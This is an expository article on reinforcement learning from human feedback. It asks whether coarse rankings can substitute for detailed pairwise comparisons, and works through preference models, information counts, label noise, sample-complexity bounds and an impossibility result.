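# Whether coarse rankings can replace detailed human comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback

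## Kinds of preference feedback and how a reward is learned from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Standard reinforcement learning scores the system's behaviour with a number called a reward, which is usually computed by a rule that a programmer writes. For many goals, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary, nobody knows how to write such a rule. In RLHF, people compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second network learns from the comparisons to assign rewards, and the system trains on those rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way in 2017 without an explicit reward function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), RLHF has since become the predominant method for aligning large language models with what people want.

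Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF usually takes thousands of them. Some researchers have instead trained rewards on a few coarse rankings, such as an order over demonstrations or over several language models, from which a program can derive any number of pairwise labels. Researchers disagree about whether such rankings can replace detailed comparisons. Both kinds of data are ordinal, since they give an order but no distances. The disagreement is therefore about how many judgments are needed to learn a reward, how large the judged items should be, and how much information is needed about the strength of each preference.

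### The procedure

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In a control task, such as a game or a simulated robot, the policy produces a trajectory, which is a recorded run of states and actions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. In a language model, the policy is the model that writes the answers. The prompt takes the place of the state, and many implementations treat a whole answer as one action.

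Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, largely by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Last, they adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score well on the reward model. In control tasks, data collection and training usually alternate. The policy produces new trajectories, the labeller compares some of them, the reward model is updated, and the policy trains again.

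*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data from this comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers and one bit recording which answer the person preferred. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) formally defines ordinal data the same way. The data doesn't include whether the person cared about the correct name or the caution, or how much.

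Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful number but can reliably say which of two is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that an isolated rating has no point of reference, so the rater has to supply one and hold it constant. In a comparison, each option is the reference for the other. However, each comparison label conveys little information.

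To get from such choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

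Suppose $A$ has reward 2 and $B$ has reward 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the judge prefers $A$ about 73% of the time. This probability would be 95% if the difference were 3, and 50% if there were no difference. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

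Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the worked case, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose $A$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $B$. The size of the loss gradient on each reward equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for $A$ and 0.73 for $B$. A comparison that the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence therefore hardly changes the model, which is the simplest way for a comparison to be redundant.

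The last step trains the policy $\pi$ on the learned reward. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term, weighted by $\tau$, penalizes the distance between the new policy and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before this step. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to give answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

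Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss, but replaces the reward with how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model.

### Kinds of feedback, from coarse to cardinal

The table orders the main kinds of feedback by how much each reveals about a single output.

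| Kind | What the judge supplies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ranking | An order over large units: demonstrations, policies, models or quality classes | The order of outputs within a unit, exceptions between units, all distances |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two trajectories or answers is better | How much better |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, with a level such as "slightly better" | Whether "slightly" means the same thing from pair to pair and person to person |
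| Cardinal rating | A judgment of size as well as order, so that differences can be compared and added | Whether the rater's scale stays constant |

A coarse ranking as a whole may hold more information than one pairwise comparison. It comes first in the table because it spreads that information over many outputs, as in T-REX, a control method that learns from ranked demonstrations. Ranking the individual answers to one prompt is a different and more laborious task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such rankings as more informative than pairwise comparisons but more expensive to label, and notes that a pairwise comparison may hide how strong the preference is.

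A score from 1 to 5 is cardinal only if the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much to the rater as the step from 1 to 2. The information annotators supply also does not always reach the reward model. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected", although some methods include the grade in the loss as a margin.

For a whole ranking of $K$ answers, the counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model is the Plackett–Luce model. With $y_1$ as the best answer and $y_K$ as the worst,

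$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The formula treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the judge has a 67% chance of picking the best one first and a 73% chance of then picking the middle one, so the chance of the whole correct ranking is the product, 49%. With $K=2$ the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

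### What "fine-grained" can mean

Fine-grained feedback may mean many judgments, judgments about small units, or judgments that record how strong a preference is. If someone correctly ranks nine runs of a walking robot from best to worst, more pairwise comparisons among those runs would add nothing, because the ranking already shows which run in each pair is better.

Judgments on smaller units could still add a good deal of information. The ranking does not show whether the third-best run placed third because of one stumble or because its gait was slow throughout. Kaufmann and colleagues call the size of the judged unit its granularity, which ranges from whole episodes through segments to single steps. Coarse units give the judge more context, but the learner must then work out which actions led to the judgment. Finer units make learning much easier but are often tedious or impractical for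 people to judge. In language models, the clearest example of small units is process reward models, whose training data label each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect.

The ranking also doesn't show how much better the best run was than the others, so a judgment of strength would add information too. More comparisons of these nine runs would be redundant, but more detail would not. A result showing that more comparisons are redundant is weak evidence that more detail is redundant, and vice versa.

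### Counting the redundancy in a ranking

A ranking of $n$ items shows which item is preferred in each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If all $n!$ possible orders are equally likely beforehand, identifying one takes $\log_2(n!)$ bits of information. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit.

| Items ranked | Pairs implied | Bits in the ranking | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
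| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 0.11 |

The gap between the number of pairs in a ranking and its information in bits comes from transitivity. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $A$ beats $C$, so a judge doesn't need to compare $A$ with $C$. A judge who never errs can sort four items, which form 6 pairs, with at most 5 comparisons, and nine items, which form 36 pairs, with at most 19, provided that each comparison is chosen based on the earlier answers. The share of pairs that can be inferred from the others grows with the length of the list.

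For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers to a prompt and turned each ranking into all its pairs. Lambert recounts that the pairs from one prompt are so highly correlated that the reward model overfits when they are shuffled into the dataset as if they were independent. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers did not get more weight just because it yielded 36 pairs.

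Coarse rankings multiply the number of labelled pairs much further. If people rank nine policies by quality and 100 outputs are sampled from each, pairing every output with every output of the other policies gives 360,000 labelled pairs, but the human ranking still provides 18.5 bits of information. The pairs may still be useful, since the reward model can learn from the outputs what good and bad behaviour look like. But each label is a guess that the better policy also produced the better output in that pair, and some of these guesses will be wrong.

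### Noise and cycles

This count assumes a judge who never errs and whose preferences are transitive. Human preference data satisfy neither condition fully.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the cost of errors for a judge who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability $p$, independently each time. For long lists, a program that wants the right order with near certainty needs about

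$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n \log_2 n$$

comparisons. Here $I(p) = 1 - H(p)$ is the information that one noisy answer conveys: one bit, less the uncertainty that the errors bring in, $H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$. A judge without errors needs about $n\log_2 n$. By this formula an error rate of 10% multiplies the number of comparisons by 2.3, and an error rate of 27%, the rate for two answers whose rewards differ by one, multiplies it by 7.8. Repeating a question to a noisy judge is therefore not redundant. The fixed rate is a simplification, because under the Bradley–Terry model errors cluster among close pairs and are rare among distant ones.

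When pairs are derived from a ranking, one mistake can make several of them wrong. If a judge ranks the worst of nine items first, eight of the 36 derived pairs are wrong.

Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a noisy judge can reveal the strength of a preference, while a perfectly reliable one reveals only its direction, because the frequency of a judge's errors depends on how far apart the options are. If repeated questions about one pair split 73 to 27, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference in reward at about 1. If they split 100 to 0, the difference could be any large number. Repeated comparisons are therefore useful for estimating the size of a reward difference, even though they seem wasteful when the aim is only to rank the options.

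Intransitive preferences can increase the number of comparisons needed even more. Suppose $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, and $C$ beats $A$. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$ imply $r(A) > r(C)$. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) sets out to remove this limit of the Bradley–Terry model. If any pattern of answers is possible, the result of comparing $A$ with $C$ can't be inferred from the other two comparisons, and nine items may need all 36.

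Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers $A, B, C$, another third $B, C, A$, and the rest $C, A, B$. Two thirds then prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds $B$ to $C$, and two thirds $C$ to $A$. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) names three sources of cycles: conflict between groups of annotators, near ties between answers that differ more in style than substance, and subjective tasks with several defensible best answers.

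It is harder to tell how common real cycles are, because noise also produces cycles. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compares three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0 in pairs, the three judgments form a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the rewards themselves contain no cycle. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, examined how consistently transitive language models are when they judge long answers to questions. Counting cycles among such judges would reveal little about people, and the count alone could not separate real intransitivity from noise.

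*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test. If option $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then under Bradley–Terry and similar models $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The language models in the study broke this rule to a statistically significant degree on every dataset. In one dilemma about whom to sacrifice, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. These results are evidence of real intransitivity in language models, which matters for RLHF when a model does the labelling, but they don't show how often people's preferences are intransitive.

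### What it means to replace comparisons

A comparison is redundant if removing it leaves the learned reward, or the policy trained on that reward, no worse by some stated measure. The same comparison may be redundant by one measure but not by another.

The easiest measure to compute is the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the judge's choice higher. Noise in the judgments limits accuracy. Even the true reward would agree with a Bradley–Terry judge on only 73% of pairs that lie one unit apart. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. Two reward models that score the same answer higher are equally accurate on that pair, even if one puts the gap at 1 and the other at 5. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely and $\tau$ is 1, the policy that results from the objective above gives the better answer 73% of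 the time with the first reward model and 99% of the time with the second. *GOPO* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between ordinal supervision and cardinal policy optimisation, because the reward model learns from the order of the answers but the policy trains on the size of the scores.

Equal performance of the resulting policy is therefore a more demanding standard, and closer to what developers want. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward fitted to comparisons may lead to a suboptimal policy, because training uses the reward for a different task from the one it was fitted on. Control studies often replace the person with a simulated labeller, a program that answers from a known reward. The known reward can also score the final policy, which makes performance easy to measure, but the program is inconsistent only in the ways its author programmed.

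The hardest standard for coarse rankings to meet is matching the results of detailed comparisons on new tasks. A few rankings may fit the training examples for the wrong reason. If the better demonstrations also happen to be longer, a reward for length explains the order as well as a reward for skill. Detailed comparisons can lead to the same kind of error. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tien and colleagues in which reward models trained on pairwise comparisons credited features unrelated to the goal, because each label carried so little information. But a comparison that looks redundant on familiar examples may rule out the wrong explanation on unfamiliar ones. For instance, a pair in which the shorter run is better would count against a reward for length.

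## What theory says an order is enough to determine

Whether a ranking is enough to learn from depends on the form the reward can take and the behaviours available to the policy, as a small example with exact numbers shows.

### A ranking of three trajectories

Suppose a walking robot's trajectories differ in two features, such as speed and stability, and the judge's reward is a weighted sum of them, $R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, with both weights positive. The robot produces three trajectories with feature values $A=(3,0)$, $B=(2,2)$ and $C=(0,3)$, so their rewards are $3w_1$, $2w_1+2w_2$ and $3w_2$. The judge ranks them $B$, $A$, $C$ from best to worst.

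$B$ beats $A$ only if $2w_1+2w_2 > 3w_1$, so the ratio $w_1/w_2$ must be below 2. $A$ beats $C$ only if $w_1 > w_2$, so the ratio must be above 1. The ranking therefore puts the ratio between 1 and 2. The robot then produces a fourth trajectory, $D=(4,-1)$, which is faster and less stable than the others.

| Further comparison | Condition on $w_1/w_2$ | What it adds to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
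| $B$ with $C$ | $B$ wins above 0.5 | Nothing |
| $D$ with $A$ | $D$ wins above 1 | Nothing |
| $D$ with $C$ | $D$ wins above 1 | Nothing |
| $D$ with $B$ | $D$ wins above 1.5 | Cuts the range in half |

Transitivity makes comparing $B$ with $C$ redundant. Comparing $D$ with $A$ is also redundant, but this follows from the features rather than from transitivity, since the judge has never ranked $D$. By preferring $A$ to $C$, the judge accepted a feature difference of $(3,-3)$, which trades stability for speed. $D$ differs from $A$ by $(1,-1)$, the same trade at a third of the size. Comparing $D$ with $B$ involves a trade the judge has not yet faced, two units of speed for three of stability.

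If the robot can only choose among $A$, $B$ and $C$, the ranking is all it needs, because $B$ is the best choice for every ratio between 1 and 2. Learning whether the ratio is 1.2 or 1.8 would not change its choice. If $D$ is also available, the robot should choose $B$ if the ratio is 1.2 and $D$ if it is 1.8.

### Choosing the best answer

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make a general argument of this kind for language models. They hold that a reward model only has to be order-consistent, meaning that for any two answers with different true rewards,

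$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. This amounts to requiring that $\hat r$ be a strictly increasing function of $r$. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, a reward model that scores them 1, 2 and 3 has the distances wrong but still picks the same winner. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. It is not enough for the training objective in the previous section, where the size of the gaps affects the policy.

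The learner sees noisy labels, not the true order. Sun and colleagues assume only that judges are right at least half the time, and more often when the two rewards are further apart. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this assumption. They prove that, under this assumption, a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels also agrees with most of the true order. But the guarantee is weak for realistic labels. Their formula requires at least 99.4% agreement with the labels to guarantee even 70% agreement with the true order, and no reward model can reach 99.4% on new pairs unless the judges almost never err.

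The experiments by Sun and colleagues are better evidence about noisy labels. They covered more than 12,000 training set-ups, which combined six language models, two Anthropic datasets (on helpfulness and harmlessness), six levels of label noise and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. A simulated labeller, built from an existing reward model, supplied the preferences with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model then picked the answer it rated highest out of 500 for each prompt, and the existing reward model scored that answer.

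The main comparison was between Bradley–Terry reward models and ordinary classifiers. The classifiers were given each answer separately, with a label for whether it had won or lost, but not the answer it was compared with. They generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher noise levels, then, training did not require a record of which answers the labeller had compared.

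The choice of pairs mattered a good deal. In one test, Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and compared either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle two often brought no improvement. Comparing answers to different prompts helped greatly in that case, because such answers differ more in quality, but it helped less when the pair was already the best and the worst. Random pairs of answers to one prompt, the usual choice in practice, were about as close in reward as the middle two. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) also notes that its theoretical results extend to comparisons across prompts.

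Two features of these experiments favoured order consistency. The labeller worked from a fixed reward, so a true order existed. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with the right order but badly wrong distances would still select the same answer. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because 12,000 runs of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, would have required too much computation. The results support learning from order for selecting answers, but they don't test whether order is enough for training a policy.

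### When ranked demonstrations lead to a better policy

In control tasks, researchers hope that a reward learned from ranked demonstrations will lead to a policy better than the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a condition that guarantees this. Its method, D-REX, makes its own rankings by training a policy to copy the demonstrator, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and ranking the noisier trajectories lower.

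The condition assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and that it differs from the true reward by at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ in any state. The new policy then has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the gap between the best possible return $J(\pi^*)$ and the average return of the demonstrations $J(\mathcal{D})$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the new one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, returns can reach 100. A reward error of 0.01 per step then adds 2 to the right side, and an error of 0.1 adds 20. Beating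 a nearly optimal demonstrator therefore requires a much more accurate reward than beating a poor one.

The theorem concerns the average demonstration. The same proof works for the best demonstration if its return replaces the average on the left side of the condition, but the condition is then harder to meet.

Any method that gives an accurate enough reward would satisfy the condition, whether or not it uses rankings. Brown and colleagues argue for rankings because rankings leave fewer candidate rewards. A reward learned only from an expert's behaviour can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal scores to a terrible policy and a mediocre one. A ranking that includes all three policies rules out such a reward. Brown and colleagues also prove that a total ranking of policies never leaves more candidates than knowing only which policy is best. In the robot example, knowing only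 that $B$ is the best of the three trajectories would limit the ratio to between 0.5 and 2, and the full ranking narrows it to between 1 and 2.

Each comparison divides the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and rules out one side. If the planes are random, each halves the remaining volume on average, and Brown and colleagues calculate that $\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$ comparisons are enough to remove $x$ per cent of the initial volume. Seven would remove 99%. They add that sampling such random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice, so D-REX relies on noise to produce varied trajectories. When there are many features, even seven random comparisons could leave most of the individual weights almost as uncertain as before, because a ball in 100 dimensions loses 99% of its volume when its radius shrinks by only 4.5%.

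### How few trajectories can suffice

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much stronger result for a reward that is linear in $p$ features. Comparisons among only $p+1$ trajectories can recover it exactly, as long as no trajectory's features are a mix of the others' with weights that sum to 1. $A$, $B$ and $C$ above meet this requirement for two features.

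The labels in this result are not bare preferences, however. Each one gives the exact strength of the preference, in the form of the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(R(\tau)-R(\tau'))$. Suppose the true weights are 1.4 and 1. $B$ then exceeds $A$ by 0.6, which corresponds to a label of about 0.65, and $A$ exceeds $C$ by 1.2, which corresponds to about 0.77. Inverting the logistic function turns the exact labels back into differences:

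$$-w_1 + 2w_2 = 0.6, \qquad 3w_1 - 3w_2 = 1.2.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = 1.4$ and $w_2 = 1$. The ratio is below 1.5, so $B$ beats $D$. Two graded judgments are therefore enough to determine a comparison that could not be determined from the complete order of the same three trajectories.

Bare preferences can approximate this result, but doing so takes many answers or carefully chosen pairs. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the developers could ask about one pair repeatedly and use the share of answers favoring one trajectory as the label. Estimating a share of 65% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 570 independent answers. If the judge never errs, the developers could instead present new pairs such as $D$ and $B$, each chosen to halve the remaining range of possible ratios. Seven such pairs would narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width,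 but the robot would have to be able to produce trajectories with exactly the right trade-offs.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that practical datasets should need significantly more than $p+1$ comparisons, because developers generally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which trajectories to choose. Without linearity, their guarantee covers only the trajectories in the dataset. Even for those, a chain of comparisons must link every pair of trajectories; otherwise the learner cannot put separate groups on the same scale.

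### What drives the number of judgments

Sample complexity is the number of judgments a learner needs before its policy's expected return comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Most of the bounds below grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes four times as many judgments. They are worst-case results that omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of judgments scales but not how many labels a project should buy.

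**Dimension.** Sun and colleagues point out that reward modelling for language models typically has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, because each answer appears in one pair. By contrast, they cite the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. Scoring each answer separately would take at least about $N \log N$ comparisons. A reward model can be trained on $N/2$ only because answers share features, as $D$ did with the ranked trajectories. The number of features $d$ therefore matters more than the number of answers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ for its algorithm, where $\kappa$ depends on the noise, so doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by eight.

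Dropping the assumption of a simple reward makes the error bounds much weaker. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward is a smooth function of $d$ features. With 100 features and moderate smoothness ($\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$ in their notation), the bound on the error shrinks as $n^{-0.04}$ with $n$ comparisons. Halving the bound would take about 67 million times as many comparisons. In practice, reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because real preferences depend on far fewer features, though this does not follow from the theorem.

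The constant $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes for the most lopsided pairs. As usually defined, it is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, 150 if they differ by up to 5, and 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. The judge almost never errs on lopsided pairs, so their labels give little information about the size of the gap. Very close pairs also have a drawback, as the experiments with middle-ranked answers showed, because their labels are nearly random. When two options differ by a fixed mix of features and only the size of the difference varies, a Bradley–Terry judge's answer is most informative about the weights at the size where the judge picks the better option about 92% of the time.

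*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits Pukdee and colleagues with the related result that the number of samples needed depends on the margin and connectivity of the comparisons. The margin is roughly how far apart the compared answers are, and connectivity is roughly how well the comparisons link the answers together.

Older bounds with a large $\kappa$ suggested that preferences are much less efficient than numerical rewards. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) derives a bound without the unfavourable dependence on $\kappa$ for bandits, in which the learner makes single choices instead of sequences. It concludes that, under the Bradley–Terry model, learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) shows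 how to convert algorithms that learn from numerical utilities into ones that learn from rankings, such that the average shortfall per round still goes to zero.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed dataset of trajectory pairs, with one noisy preference for each pair. Coverage, $C$, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the data include it. If the best policy does something in one run in ten and the data contain it in one run in a thousand, $C$ is at least 100. For trajectories of $H$ steps, the learner needs about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ preferences, assuming the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the function classes are rich enough to contain the true reward and the values derived from it.

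Asking more questions about the same trajectories cannot make up for poor coverage. *OPRIDE* (2026) derives an error bound for a similar setting, with one term roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the dataset size. This term does not shrink as the number of preference queries grows. Once it dominates, further comparisons are redundant, even though the learned policy may still be poor.

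The factor $H^4$ overstates the effect of a longer horizon $H$, because returns also grow with $H$. If the allowed error is a fixed share of the maximum return, the requirement grows as $H^2$. Ren and Xie prove that $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable when each trajectory has a single numerical score, and their upper bound for preferences has the same leading term. With a score for every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. By these figures, judging whole trajectories takes $H$ times as many trajectories but no more labels, because scoring every step takes $H$ labels per trajectory.

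All this assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner with one outcome label per trajectory may need a number of trajectories that grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. By their formula, a 20-step task could require more than 260,000 trajectories.

### Longer rankings and category scores

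A developer could try to learn more from each question by asking for a ranking of several options. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier guarantees did not improve as rankings got longer, and sometimes got worse, despite the extra information. With $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm's shortfall is at most about $d/\sqrt{KT}$, and they prove no algorithm can do better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$.

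The upper bound implies that rankings of eight options need a quarter as many rounds as pairs do. But a perfectly reliable judge who sorts eight options two at a time may need 16 comparisons. If a judge's effort grows in the same way, each ranking could take 16 times as much work as a pair, which would outweigh the guaranteed fourfold reduction in rounds. The lower bound does not rule out a sixteenfold reduction, which would roughly offset the extra work.

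These results also rest on the Plackett–Luce model, which may exaggerate the information in a ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that, under this model, a learner could put several copies of $A$ and $B$ into one question and get several independent comparisons of the two. The paper warns that this saving in questions may be an artefact, since a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently. Splitting a ranking into pairs instead keeps the data but, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out, discards the joint structure.

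*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) analyses another coarse signal, a score from 0 to $K-1$ at the end of each episode. It assumes that the learner knows how actions change the state, and that the chance of each score depends on a weighted sum of the episode's features. The learner's total shortfall from the best policy over $N$ episodes then grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{N}$, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. These scores give more than an order, because the algorithm maximises the expected score and so treats the step from 0 to 1 as worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

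The constants in this bound are very large and include a factor of $e^{8B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights, so raising $B$ by 1 multiplies the bound by about 3,000. The theorem also assumes that a matrix of feature differences is invertible. As defined, it never is, because adding the same vector to every category's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one category's weights at zero would remove this problem, and Elahi and colleagues suggest a regularised estimate for such cases.

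The experiments used a much smaller confidence margin than the theoretical one. A simulated agent on an eight-by-eight grid had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous cell. It learned an optimal policy over 6,000 episodes from scores with four or six levels, and learned more slowly when some scores were replaced with random ones. The scores came from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so these experiments do not show how well the method would work with a person whose standards change over time.

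### Choosing comparisons, and the assumptions behind the choice

The lowest comparison counts in this theory depend on choosing well which items to compare. If a developer wants to order nine items and knows nothing about their features, the order becomes certain only after the judge has compared all eight pairs of items that are next to each other in it. This takes about 98 comparisons on average if the developer draws pairs at random from the 36, but at most 19 if each choice uses the earlier answers. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), such adaptive choice requires immediate access to each answer, time to ask the questions one after another, and reliable judgments. Developers who send large batches to annotators have neither the immediate access nor the time, and noisy or cyclic preferences make the judgments less reliable.

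Features allow some planning in advance. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) selects a small collection of sets for the judge to compare. It uses D-optimal design, a statistical criterion that aims to minimize the volume of the remaining uncertainty about the weights. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four items from 100, so the algorithm searches random subsets of the possibilities instead of checking them all.

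This kind of design depends on how well its features capture what judges care about. In the robot example, the learner concluded that $D$ beats $A$ without asking a judge. If $D$ also damages the floor, and neither feature records damage, a judge might well prefer $A$. Only a comparison of $D$ and $A$ could reveal the mistake, and the learner would have classified that comparison as redundant.

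## What theory says an order cannot determine

Suppose a developer has to choose between two language models, A and B, that differ on only two prompts. A gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and B writes the better birthday poem. If the reward gaps are 10 for the dose and 1 for the poem, A is better overall by 9, but if the gaps are reversed, B is better by 9. A judge who never errs gives the same labels in both cases, one win for A and one for B.

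In the robot example, comparing one more pair of trajectories could settle which was best. Here, comparing the two answers to each prompt again would only repeat the labels the developer already has.

### An impossibility theorem for comparisons of answers

Whitfill and Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no learning algorithm can overcome this ambiguity. They assume a finite number of prompts and answers, and a single developer with preferences over whole models. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy independence, which means that if the developer prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third model in the same proportion does not change that preference. These axioms imply that the developer values a model by adding up the rewards of its answers across prompts.

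The algorithm can receive any number of pairwise comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It must then choose a model from a feasible set, such as the models that the network can represent and that stay close to the pretrained one. The theorem states that no algorithm picks the most preferred model for every feasible set and every preference. The proof, like the example above, involves two developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better but weight the prompts differently. Their data are identical, so the algorithm must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

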